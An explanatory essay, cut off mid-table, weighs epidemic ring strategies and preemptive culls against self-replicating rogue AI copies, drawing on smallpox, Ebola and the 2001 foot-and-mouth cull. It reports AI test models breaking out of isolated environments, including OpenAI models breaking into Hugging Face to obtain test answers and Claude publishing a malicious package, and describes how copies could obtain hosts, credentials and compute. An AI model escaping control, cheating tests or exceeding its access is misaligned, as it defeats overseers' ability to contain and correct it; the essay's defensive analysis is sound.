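# Ring strategies and preemptive culling applied to computers near rogue AI copies

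## What ring strategies are and how AI copies could spread between machines

A ring strategy controls an outbreak by acting on everything within a chosen distance, or a chosen number of contacts, of each detected case. Health workers have used ring strategies against smallpox and Ebola, and agricultural authorities have used them against livestock and fruit tree diseases. In principle, defenders could also use them against AI models that copy themselves between computers without permission, by securing, disconnecting or shutting down the machines near each copy they find.

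A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A rogue copy is a running instance of a model, together with its weights, that operates without the permission or control of anyone responsible for it. A host is a physical or virtual computer that runs or could run a copy.

### Three responses to a detected case

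The most obvious response to an infection is to remove the case by isolating the patient, slaughtering the sick herd or wiping the infected computer. Authorities can also protect the case's contacts. Ring vaccination does this by vaccinating those contacts, and often their contacts too, instead of the whole population. The nearest equivalent for computers is hardening, which makes a computer more difficult to infect while it keeps running, for example by patching its software or replacing its passwords.

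The harshest option is the preemptive cull, which destroys or shuts down units that are not known to be infected but may be, or may become so later. A contiguous cull applies this to every unit that shares a boundary with an infected one, as Britain did with farms during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Computers can also be isolated, a milder measure that cuts a host's network connections without erasing it or switching it off.

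Ring strategies act on units that look healthy for two reasons. Some of these units are already infected but show no signs, so a response that waits for signs always lags behind the outbreak. Acting on the others leaves fewer susceptible neighbours, which reduces spread.

The two reasons favour different measures. Hardening helps with susceptible neighbours but does little about hidden infection, because patching a host that already carries a copy leaves the copy running. Isolation stops a hidden copy from spreading but does not remove it. Shutting the host down and wiping it deals with both problems but can cause collateral damage, the loss that such measures impose on uninfected hosts, their owners and the people who depend on them. If two of a host's ten neighbours carry a hidden copy, culling all ten removes both copies but also wipes eight clean machines. An inspection that could tell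 the infected machines from the clean ones would remove most of the case for the cull, so the choice depends heavily on how reliably and quickly anyone can inspect a host.

### Three quantities that decide whether a ring works

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If a rogue copy can reach ten hosts and has a one-in-five chance of infecting each before defenders remove it, R is 2, and 100 infections lead to 200 more, then 400, then 800. If defenders harden six of the ten hosts in time, R falls to 0.8, and 100 infections lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51. An outbreak dies out if R stays below 1, so defenders can end this one even though four of the ten hosts remain vulnerable. R also depends on how long each infection lasts. A copy that infects one new host every three days has an R of 4 if it runs for twelve days, but below 1 if defenders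 remove it after two.

Generation time is the average time from one infection to the infections it causes. If R is 2 and the generation time is 14 days, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches its second generation after four weeks, with four cases in that generation. If the generation time is two days, it reaches its fourteenth generation in the same period, with 16,384 cases in that generation. Generation time also determines how quickly a ring must be set up. If investigators need three days to reach the contacts of a case and the generation time is two days, some of those contacts will already have infected others, and a ring one contact deep will miss those newer infections.

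A dispersal kernel is a curve showing how the chance of transmission falls with distance from an infected unit. For example, an infected farm might have three neighbours within one kilometre, ten more out to three kilometres and a hundred more out to ten. If the chance of infection is 20% for each farm in the nearest group, 5% in the middle group and 0.5% in the outermost, the infected farm will infect 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 others on average, for an R of 1.6. Emptying the nearest three farms in time brings R down to 1.0, and emptying the next ten as well brings it to 0.5. Emptying the outer hundred would remove the remaining 0.5, but 199 in every 200 of those farms would not have caught the infection from this source anyway.

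Even the inner ring looks like a poor trade if one counts only direct infections, since it destroys three farms to prevent 0.6 of a case. It can be justified by the chain of later cases that each prevented infection would have started. The argument for culling therefore depends heavily on the estimate of R and on whether the ring closes before the infection has passed through it.

### What a rogue copy needs

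To run, an AI copy needs its weights, a network connection and a host with enough memory, usually on an accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic that models use). To spread, it also needs money or a way into other machines or services, such as credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens). *RepliBench*, a set of 201 test tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the abilities involved into four: acquiring resources, extracting the weights from where they are stored, replicating onto new computing hardware, and persisting there.

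Large models are harder to copy between machines than small ones because they need more memory. Some of the largest may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), and models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily watch them and switch them off. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up five terabytes. Running it would take more than sixty accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and sending its weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about eleven hours. Few hosts have enough memory, and both the transfer and the computing load are hard to hide.

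Small models could spread to far more machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, none of which could have held it alone. The model ran very slowly, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that rate, a copy that had to read and write 100,000 tokens to take over its next device would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double in number over days, not hours, which would give defenders more time between generations than most computer worms do.

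A model that fits on a device may also be unable to do anything there. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model (768 megabytes) on a cheap household computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Zhou and Freeman point out that a copy moving to a new host could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. Any ring is therefore affected by whether the weights are public. If a developer keeps its weights secret, every rogue copy comes from a theft, and removing all the copies and stored files ends the outbreak. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and restart the outbreak the next day.

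A copy gets its host by breaking in or by renting. Breaking in means exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen credential or tricking somebody. The victim may notice a slow machine or an unexplained bill. We learn little about this step from the Anthropic study, because its simulated devices accepted connections without a password. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, raised this objection among several others, and Saxton notes that the study presents its results as an upper bound. The objection is reasonable, but insecure household devices are common enough to make the study's assumption plausible.

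Renting requires an account with a provider and a way to pay. In earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models did consistently well at obtaining computing power from providers but struggled more to copy themselves onto it and keep access. Those weaknesses have since narrowed. On one test of self-replication by hacking, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Renting a machine leaves no hacking victim to raise the alarm, and the provider will probably look less closely at a customer who pays than at one who doesn't.

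### What makes two hosts neighbours

"Near" mostly means geographically close for farms, but for hosts it has to mean adjacent. Two hosts are adjacent if one is more likely than a random host to be infected from the other, and at least six kinds of adjacency matter.

| What the hosts share | What a copy on one host can do | Who can list the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A network | Scan for other machines and attack them from inside the firewall | The network's operator |
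| An account or payer | Start or enter machines with the account's own rights | The provider, or a payment company across several providers |
| A credential | Log in with a password, key or token found on the first host | The owner, given good records |
| Unpatched software | Reuse an attack that has already worked | Nobody completely; internet scans find some |
| A provider | Repeat a sign-up that succeeded, or attack the provider's management systems | The provider |
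| A model family | Use weights and hardware already in place, or a trick that works on similar models | The developer for a closed model, nobody for a public one |

A shared network is the classic route for a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help. Zhou and Freeman describe earlier work in which AI agents scanned a network, exploited a flaw and copied model weights to another machine across a cluster of accelerators. Software can also link hosts that have no network in common. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) recounts a test that went wrong, in which Anthropic's Claude published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. Nobody could have identified those 15 in advance from a map of buildings or cables. A rogue copy could use the same route to reach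 new hosts.

Unlike the other links between hosts, a shared model family can matter even if the hosts never exchange anything. If one instance has tried to copy itself, other instances of the same model given similar tasks may try too, because of a common cause rather than contagion. This is a reason to inspect the other instances, and a weaker reason to shut them down.

None of these relations behaves like physical distance. Two farms are separated by a single distance, which is the same in both directions and which anyone with a map can measure. A host has a different set of neighbours under each kind of adjacency, and the relation may run only one way. For example, a key stored on a laptop may open a server that holds nothing useful for getting into the laptop. Location is a poor stand-in for these links. Machines in one office are often on one network, but two machines in the same rack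 may have different owners and share little beyond a power supply, and two on different continents may share an administrator's password.

The shape of the kernel also changes. Infection between farms tends to decline with distance, so a ring of moderate width can catch much of it. A software flaw may link a host about equally to every other machine on the internet with the same flaw, in which case distance can't guide where to draw a ring. Renting makes rings even less effective, because a copy with money can choose a host that had no earlier connection to it. The only remaining link is the account or the payment, which a ring drawn on the network would miss.

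Unlike farmers, defenders can remove adjacency between hosts in seconds. An administrator who replaces a shared credential moves every host that relied on it further from the infected one, without switching any of them off. But as the table's last column shows, whoever finds the copy often cannot see the whole list of neighbours and has to ask someone else for it.

### What had happened by late 2026

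Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, which headlines tend to conflate. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems by technical means or trickery, as human criminals have long done. As of October 9, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and infiltration were hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

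In the best-known incident, which came to light in July 2026, OpenAI models under test left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test, Scientific American reported. Anthropic's incidents involved much less breaking out. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, Miner writes, in which Claude reached the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

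These were intrusions by agents, which can act on a distant machine while their weights stay on the developer's servers. In that case, the developer can end the intrusion by stopping the run. The developer can't do this after a full escape, when a copy of the weights is running on machines it doesn't control, and a ring around that copy might then be needed.

Public reporting up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed full escape. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but they expected small models to be skilled enough by the end of the year. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against an escape than it sounds, because a copy on somebody else's hardware might give its developer no sign that it exists. *…but have the weights left the server?*, an essay written after the July breach, calls on OpenAI to show that no copy of the weights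 got out, though its author thinks it unlikely that one did.

A rogue copy could also run inside the developer's own data centre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes unauthorised copies of this kind from weights that someone steals and runs on outside hardware. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing an inside copy, but it would be easier to put a ring around, because one company controls the infected host and most of its neighbours and can shut them all down without asking anyone, whereas the machines near an outside copy belong to other people.

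## Ring vaccination against smallpox and Ebola

Ring vaccination is the mildest ring strategy and has the best evidence behind it, from campaigns against smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s and against Ebola since 2015. These campaigns give some idea of how much defenders could achieve by hardening computers near a rogue AI copy instead of shutting them down.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was a viral disease whose severe form typically killed 16–25% of the unvaccinated people who caught it, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up their campaign to eradicate it. According to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, the plan was for each country to vaccinate 80% of its population, collect weekly reports from all health units, and vaccinate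 the contacts and neighbours of every case. Ring vaccination was therefore part of the plan from the start, but mass vaccination took up most of the early effort. In Guinea, each team vaccinated an average of 2,000 people a day for two years, according to *Smallpox Eradication*.

The 80% target was enough in some countries and failed in others. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of the campaign's lessons for malaria, gives the example of Central Java in Indonesia. A 1969 survey found that more than 95% of the 23 million people there were vaccinated, yet the area recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the 5% whom vaccinators had missed. That 5% was more than a million people, who probably lived close together instead of being spread evenly among the vaccinated. Vaccinators kept returning to groups that were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, so they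 gave more doses without reaching the people who needed them.

An alternative emerged in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, mainly because William Foege, an American doctor working with the US Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), did not have enough vaccine to cover the area around an outbreak near Ogoja. Missionaries with two-way radios sent people to the surrounding villages and reported where they had found smallpox. Foege's team vaccinated in those villages first, then used the remaining doses where market routes and family ties suggested the disease would appear next. The outbreak soon stopped, although the team had vaccinated fewer than half the people in the area.

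The regional campaign had five years to end transmission in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. About a year and a half in, it switched from mass vaccination to this method, which became known as surveillance and containment, and it reached zero cases on time and under budget, as Foege recalled in *Confronting emerging infections* (1998). This is a participant's account, and nobody ran a comparison. Mass vaccination had also protected a great many people before the switch, which must have lowered R, so it is hard to say how much the rings alone reduced transmission.

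India ran a more systematic version from late 1973. Health workers went from village to village, and later from house to house, showing people a picture of a smallpox patient and asking whether they had seen anyone with a similar rash. When they found a case, a containment team listed household members and recent visitors, then vaccinated them and the people in the surrounding houses. Watchmen stood at the patient's door day and night to keep the patient in and make sure any visitor got the vaccine. Reported cases rose from about 88,000 in 1973 to about 188,000 in 1974, partly because the searches found outbreaks that routine reports had missed. India had its last locally acquired case in May 1975.

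The guards mattered because a vaccine cannot stop someone who is already infectious from infecting others. The Indian method isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts.

### The Ebola trial in Guinea

Ebola is an often fatal viral disease that spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of ring vaccination near the end of the West African epidemic of 2013–16. Nobody had run a randomised trial of ring vaccination against smallpox.

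When a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed everyone who had lived with the patient, exchanged visits with them after symptoms began, cared for them without protection or prepared the body for burial. It then added contacts of contacts, meaning the patient's neighbours and the households of high-risk contacts who lived elsewhere. The median ring had about 80 people. The researchers closed the list before they randomly assigned the ring to get the vaccine at once or 21 days later, so that nobody could add or drop names to suit the assignment.

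The researchers randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to delayed vaccination. They counted only cases that began ten days or more after assignment, since people who fell ill earlier had probably caught the virus before a vaccine could protect them. There were no such cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, compared with 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 100%. The interval is wide because there were only 16 cases, spread over seven rings. Side effects were common but nearly always mild, and the three people whose serious reactions may have come from the vaccine all recovered.

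The ten-day rule is reasonable for measuring a vaccine, but it overstates how well the ring stops an outbreak. In the first ten days, 20 eligible people in the immediate rings fell ill and 21 in the delayed rings, so the vaccine made almost no difference in that period. Those 21 were 57% of the 37 cases in the delayed rings, so even a perfect vaccine given on the day of the draw would have come too late for more than half of them. This problem of hidden infection was so large partly because teams took about ten days on average from a patient's first symptoms to include the ring in the trial.

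Vaccination also missed many people within the rings. The 51 rings assigned to immediate vaccination contained 4,539 people, and fewer than half got the vaccine at once, because the others were ineligible (children and pregnant women, for example), absent or unwilling. In these rings, seven eligible people who had missed the vaccine later developed Ebola. Counting everyone in the randomised rings, vaccinated or not, Henao-Restrepo and colleagues estimated that immediate vaccination prevented 64.6% of the later cases, but their trial was too small to measure this effect reliably. They drew no ring around 281 of the 476 cases in Guinea during the trial, mostly in the early months while they were still training their teams.

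### North Kivu, where many cases were on no list

In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, a province with more than a hundred armed groups. Ring vaccination began a week later. WHO's *Preliminary results on the efficacy of rVSV-ZEBOV-GP Ebola vaccine* (2019) covers the first 951 cases. Teams managed to form rings around most of them, starting a median of seven days after the patient's first symptoms, and vaccinated about 91% of the people they listed, far more than in Guinea. Of 68,279 vaccinated contacts of contacts, seven developed Ebola, only two of them ten days or more after vaccination. WHO estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 97.5%. This estimate compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people without randomisation, so it is weaker evidence than the Guinea trial, though it agrees with the trial's result.

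Even so, the outbreak became the second largest on record, with 3,481 cases and 2,299 deaths, according to *A community-based contact isolation strategy to reduce the spread of Ebola virus disease*. Vaccine failure was not the main problem, since 880 of the 951 cases in the period that WHO analysed were in unvaccinated people. Insecurity and refusals kept teams from setting up any ring around 175 cases, and many infections came from contacts whom nobody had named. Doctors Without Borders said in 2019 that "as few as 32 percent" of new cases traced back to known contacts, as KSL reported in *Aid group*.

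Polonsky, Böhning and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Use of Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Completeness of Contact Tracing*, examined where tracing failed in Beni, one of the worst-hit districts. They used a statistical method that estimates how many cases are missing from a list by looking at the pattern of cases on it. By their estimate, tracers listed contacts for 99% of the patients who had any, but found infected contacts for only 48% of the patients who had infected someone. Visiting tens of thousands of people every day for three weeks in a war zone is much harder than asking patients for names, which is fairly easy. The tracers had 74,181 people to follow and found 396 infections, about one per 187 people.

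Listed contacts were not always followed up either. In one week of December 2019, WHO reported 27 new cases, of whom 20 were registered contacts but only ten were under regular follow-up.

### Rings in 2025 and 2026

Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus, on 30 January 2025. Four days later, a ring vaccination trial enrolled its first participant, as Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial*. They had tried to run the same trial in 2022, but that year's outbreak ended before they could enrol anyone. By 2025 they had doses in cold storage in the country, a protocol that had passed ethical review, and trained staff they could call up overnight.

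Later that year, health workers used the licensed Ebola vaccine in Bulape, in Congo's Kasai province. They started with contacts, contacts of contacts and health workers, then extended vaccination to whole communities. The outbreak ended with 53 confirmed and 11 probable cases. The health minister said that more than 27,000 people had been vaccinated, according to the Associated Press (2025), while Gavi's *Three months to halt Ebola* puts the total above 47,500. Both figures amount to several hundred people vaccinated per case. Mwamba, Angendu and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Strategies Implemented in Response to the 16th Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, attribute much of the high uptake to work with local leaders. Because many measures ran at once, it is unclear how much the vaccine contributed to ending the outbreak.

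The most recent ring campaign is going badly. In May 2026 Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola, after the disease had spread undetected for weeks. No approved vaccine existed for it. In July a WHO official said that 80% of new cases were people not on the contact lists (Newsday, 2026). The Tumaini trial, which vaccinates contacts of confirmed cases, began only in October, using the existing Ebola vaccine. On 30 November researchers added the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo (Epicentre, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026).

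By 2 December the outbreak had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and teams were following up 79–84% of listed contacts each week against a target of 95%, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That rate covers only people on the lists, so it may be high even when most of the spread is among people who were never listed. Ring vaccination started five months late with a vaccine made for a different virus, so it would be unfair to say the strategy failed, but the outbreak does show how little it can offer under those conditions.

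### Why rings suited these diseases

Smallpox was close to an ideal target for ring vaccination. Its rash was easy to recognise, so villagers who had been shown a picture could report cases without a laboratory test. It spread mostly between people in close contact, which kept the list of likely victims short. The incubation period was usually 10–14 days, and immunity from the vaccine developed faster than the disease, so vaccination could still prevent illness if given within three or four days of exposure. The virus also had no animal reservoir, so it could not return from nature once the last human chain of infection ended.

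Ebola shares some of these features. WHO says rings work because the virus spreads through human contact, about two weeks pass between one case and the next, and investigators can identify the people at risk. Early symptoms are less distinctive than a smallpox rash, though, so teams usually need a laboratory test to confirm a case. The vaccine may still help people who are already infected. In *Effect of Recombinant Vesicular Stomatitis Virus–Zaire Ebola Virus Vaccination*, a study of patients at a Congolese treatment centre, 25% of those vaccinated before their symptoms began died, compared with 63% of the unvaccinated, and it made no difference whether they were vaccinated before or after exposure.

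Unlike smallpox, Ebola can return after the last known case, because the virus can persist in survivors and can pass from animals to people. Guinea declared itself free of the disease on 29 December 2015, and laboratories confirmed two new cases less than three months later, according to *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak*. Ring vaccination can end an Ebola outbreak, but health authorities then have to keep vaccine and staff ready for the next one.

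### The ring condition

A simple formula shows how good a ring has to be. Let R be the reproduction number without the ring, c the share of onward infections that investigators trace, e the share of those that they reach before they transmit, and v the probability that the measure then works. One case causes R infections. Investigators trace cR of them, reach ceR in time and neutralise cevR. The others transmit as before, so the reproduction number falls to about

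R(1 − c·e·v).

The outbreak shrinks if each case causes fewer than one new infection on average, which requires c·e·v to exceed 1 − 1/R. The ring therefore has to stop more than a third of onward infections if R is 1.5, and more than two-thirds if R is 3.

Suppose that R = 3, c = 0.8, e = 0.9 and v = 0.95. The product of the three shares is 0.684, so R falls to 3 × 0.316, or about 0.95. The ring only just succeeds, even though all three shares are high. An outbreak with 100 current cases would shrink by about 5% per generation and reach a total of about 1,900 cases before it died out.

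A small delay is enough to undo this. If infected contacts start to transmit at times spread evenly from day 4 to day 14 after exposure, a team that reaches them on day 5 is in time for 90% of them, which gives the 0.95 above. If the team arrives on day 6, e drops to 0.8 and R rises to 1.18. The 100 cases then grow to about 500 in the tenth generation, instead of shrinking to about 60. R reaches 1 with a delay of about five and a half hours from the start of day 5. If the infection spread ten times as fast, with contacts starting to transmit between 10 and 34 hours after exposure, that delay would be about 33 minutes.

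Tracing limits which outbreaks the ring can control. Even if e and v are both 1, the ring cannot control an outbreak with R above 1/(1 − c). The table applies this limit to the Congolese outbreaks, using the share of new cases that came from contact lists as a rough estimate of c. For Beni, the share is the 396 infected contacts divided by the district's 923 cases.

| Outbreak | New cases on contact lists | Highest R that a perfect ring could control |
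|---|---|---|
| Beni, 2018–20 | 43% | 1.75 |
| North Kivu outbreak, low point in 2019 | 32% | 1.5 |
| North Kivu outbreak, one week in December 2019 | 74% | 3.9 |
| Bundibugyo outbreak, July 2026 | 20% | 1.25 |

The formula treats all infections alike, which is a serious simplification. Polonsky and colleagues found that about 14% of patients in Beni accounted for 80% of onward transmission. A ring can therefore do better or worse than the formula predicts, depending on whether it catches those patients. The formula also leaves out the second layer of the ring. If a team reaches a contact too late, the people that contact infected may already be listed as contacts of contacts, and the team may still reach them in time. This is probably why teams in Guinea and North Kivu put so much effort into the outer layer, which made up most of the people they listed.

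### Hardening as the counterpart of vaccination

For a rogue copy, the tracing term c is the share of its onward infections that land on hosts somebody has listed. Defenders have one advantage over contact tracers, because login records and network logs can be more complete than a sick person's memory. But a copy with administrator rights may be able to delete the logs, and the owner of one host often cannot see the others. For Claude's malicious PyPI package, listing the machines on the same network would have given a c of zero. Long lists also cause the problem tracers had in Beni. A cloud provider could take minutes to list every host that shares an account or credential with the infected one, and then days to work out which of them are infected.

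Speed determines e. A patch protects a host as soon as it takes effect, whereas WHO assumes that the Ebola vaccine needs about ten days. An organisation with good records can also replace a credential on thousands of its own machines at once. That may be more than fast enough if copies need days to spread, as Zhou and Freeman expect of small models. Reaching other people's machines takes much longer, because somebody has to find the owners and persuade them to act. About a third of the eligible people in Guinea's randomised rings went unvaccinated, mostly because they did not consent or were away, and there is little reason to expect computer owners to respond better to a stranger's warning. Preparation could help, as it did in Uganda. Before an outbreak, providers could test their procedures for replacing credentials and agree on whom to call.

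The comparison is weakest for v. A vaccine trains the body to recognise the pathogen, so it protects a person whether the virus comes from a patient, a contaminated object or a corpse. A patch closes only one flaw, so a copy can still reach the host through a different flaw, a stolen password or an employee who runs the wrong program. The patch's v against the copy may therefore be low even if it fully fixes that one flaw.

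Suppose that a rogue copy makes half of its infections through one software flaw, 30% with stolen credentials and 20% by other means. With R, c and e as in the earlier example, patching the flaw on every host that defenders reach in time gives v = 0.5 and lowers R only from 3 to 1.92. Replacing the credentials as well raises v to 0.8 and lowers R to 1.27, so the outbreak still grows. To stop the growth, defenders would need a v of at least 0.93. The calculation also favors the defenders by assuming that a copy gives up when its usual route is closed. An ordinary worm with one built-in attack would do so, but a capable model might try something else.

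Vaccines have a similar weakness when the pathogen changes. *The vaccination paradox* points out that vaccines licensed against the Ebola virus do not automatically protect against Sudan or Bundibugyo virus. But researchers can identify which virus is spreading, and a person infected with Bundibugyo virus will not start passing on Sudan virus because a vaccine blocks Bundibugyo. A rogue copy could switch methods from one computer to the next. Some forms of hardening are closer to a real vaccine because they do not depend on the copy's route. An administrator can, for example, configure a server to run only approved programs or to refuse the large downloads that a set of weights requires. These measures disrupt work more than a patch does, and few owners could apply them within hours.

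Hardening an already infected host can also give defenders a false sense of security. If an administrator replaces the passwords on a machine where a copy is still running, the copy can read the new ones. Defenders would have to inspect each host before giving it new credentials and keep monitoring it afterwards, much as health workers visit vaccinated contacts for weeks. If they cannot inspect hosts reliably, or cannot identify the routes a copy is using, they may instead disconnect or shut down neighbouring hosts, which blocks every route at once.

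## How Britain carried out the 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

In 2001 Britain slaughtered the livestock on more than 8,000 farms with no confirmed infection to end an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. The virus infects cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, causing fever and blisters. It kills few adult animals, but it lowers milk yields, and a country with an outbreak loses much of its livestock export trade. Vaccines existed, but European Union law banned their routine use and allowed emergency use only as part of a slaughter policy. The campaign left unusually detailed records of what happens when authorities kill animals on farms near an infected one and the owners object.

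### Silent spread through the sheep markets

Investigators traced the epidemic to a pig farm in Northumberland, where the pigs had probably caught the virus from unprocessed waste food. Mansley, a government vet, concludes in *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic* that wind probably carried the virus to sheep and cattle on a farm five kilometres away. On 13 February that farm sent 19 sheep to Hexham market, where a dealer bought ten and mixed them with 174 others. The 184 animals spent almost two days in close contact at Hexham and at Longtown, one of Europe's biggest sheep markets, before they entered the national trade. Mansley estimates that their movements took the infection to as many as 79 premises before 20 February. Sheep often show only mild, brief signs of the disease, so farmers had little chance of noticing it.

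A vet at an abattoir in Essex reported suspicious signs in pigs on 19 February, and a laboratory confirmed the disease the next day. By then at least 57 farms had the virus, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food at first restricted movements around the known cases, then on 23 February closed the livestock markets and banned the movement of susceptible animals throughout Britain. In those three days the virus probably reached another 62 farms, partly because a ban on exports had sent dealers looking for other buyers. Many people in the industry thought even the ban on 23 February was premature, since only five premises had confirmed infection. The National Audit Office concluded that, in retrospect, an immediate ban would have worked better.

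Before the ban, trade could link farms hundreds of kilometres apart, so a ring drawn around the Northumberland pig farm would have missed most of the infected farms. From the second week, most spread was local. The ministry attributed 78% of all cases in the epidemic to spread from an infected farm less than three kilometres away, which made rings based on distance plausible.

### From inspections to preemptive culls

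At first the ministry slaughtered livestock on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms whose animals had been exposed to infected animals or to the virus in some other way. It planned to inspect the remaining livestock within three kilometres of each infected farm every 48 hours. By 20 March this meant visiting 8,365 premises, and the ministry had had just over 300 vets when the epidemic began. Inspection was the main alternative to culling livestock on neighbouring farms, but as the epidemic approached its peak, the ministry had too few staff to keep it up. It cut back inspections in many areas and stopped them in Cumbria, the county with the most cases.

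On 15 March the ministry approved a cull of about 700,000 sheep on 2,000 farms within three kilometres of infected premises in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. It feared that these flocks had picked up the virus through Longtown market without showing signs. The cull began on 22 March and ended in mid-May, although the ministry never completed it in Cumbria. Mansley reports that of 115 culled flocks given blood tests, only two tested positive. This suggests that few of the flocks were infected, although these tests can miss animals infected only a few days earlier.

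On 23 March the government decided to cull susceptible animals on farms bordering an infected one, after disease modellers advised that waiting for signs of disease was too risky. The policy took effect on 27 March. Slaughter teams aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of the farmer's report, and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of confirmation. On 26 April, with more vets available, the ministry began to spare cattle on neighbouring farms if they showed no signs and the farm took good precautions against infection. It also allowed exemptions for some rare breeds.

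Daily cases had peaked at 50 on 30 March, but scattered outbreaks continued until 30 September. In this last phase the ministry made more use of measures that left healthy herds alive. From late July it required drivers to disinfect their vehicles before entering and leaving each of the 2,700 farms in a zone around Thirsk in Yorkshire, and patrols checked day and night. Inspectors initially found fault with more than 15% of the vehicles and footbaths they checked, and that share fell to about 5% by mid-September. The National Audit Office considered such zones important in ending the epidemic. They were more like hardening computers than culling them, and they needed a large staff.

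### What the cull destroyed and what it cost

Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, counted 2,026 infected farms, 250 suspected cases and 8,570 farms culled preemptively. That is more than four preemptive culls for each infected farm. Of the farms culled preemptively, 5,312 were "at risk" farms, mainly dangerous contacts and contiguous farms, and 3,260 fell under the 3 km cull and various local culls (these figures sum to two more than the total). In the main local cull, in north-west Wales, the ministry killed livestock on all farms that had bought sheep from Welshpool market while the virus was passing through it, so this ring followed trade links instead of distance.

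The authorities killed about 4.2 million animals to control the disease, not counting many newborn lambs and calves. About half the cattle and 72% of the sheep came from farms without confirmed infection. Another 2.3 million animals died under schemes for livestock that farmers could not move or sell because of the restrictions. The 1967–68 epidemic infected more farms (2,364), but the government killed only 442,000 animals. By 2001 farms were larger, and the contiguous and 3 km culls were new. Even so, Britain killed fewer animals per infected farm in 2001 than its neighbours. It killed about 2,070 per infected farm, compared with 10,300 in the Netherlands, which had only 26 infected farms.

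The National Audit Office put the public cost of the epidemic at over £3 billion, including £1,158 million in compensation for slaughtered animals and destroyed materials. The private sector lost more than £5 billion, mostly in tourism, because closed footpaths and pictures of burning carcasses kept visitors away. People spent much of that money elsewhere in the economy, so the Treasury estimated the net loss at less than £2 billion. Most of the private loss fell on businesses that kept no animals, and they received very little compensation. These figures cover the whole epidemic, and it is unclear how much the preemptive culls added to them.

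### Who counted as a neighbour

Many British farms consist of scattered fields, so it was often hard to tell which farms bordered an infected one. The agricultural census gave each farm's location only as a single point, usually the farmhouse, so officials had to work out the boundaries case by case from maps and local knowledge. An infected farm typically bordered up to six others, but in some areas several dozen parcels of land with livestock surrounded it, and officials had to trace the owner of each parcel. Some owners had never registered their animals as the law required, so staff found these animals only on patrols and visits.

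A farm that shared a boundary with an infected farm could also be in less danger than it appeared, because its animals might be nowhere near the adjoining fields. In Devon the ministry called off some culls for this reason, and vets could order the slaughter of only part of a holding. Practice varied between areas. One critic quoted in Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous culling discord* said the definition in Devon had more to do with the ministry's convenience than with veterinary science.

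The same problem would be worse with computers. A company may have machines in several data centres under several accounts, and a rule that treated the whole company as one neighbour would shut down many machines that the infected one could not reach.

### Missed targets and uneven enforcement

The table gives the share of farms where slaughter was completed within the target time, counting only farms for which the National Audit Office had usable records. The targets did not yet exist in the first period.

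| Type of farm | Target | Before 27 March | After 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 24 hours from the farmer's report | 14% | 51% |
| Contiguous | 48 hours from confirmation next door | 6% | 45% |

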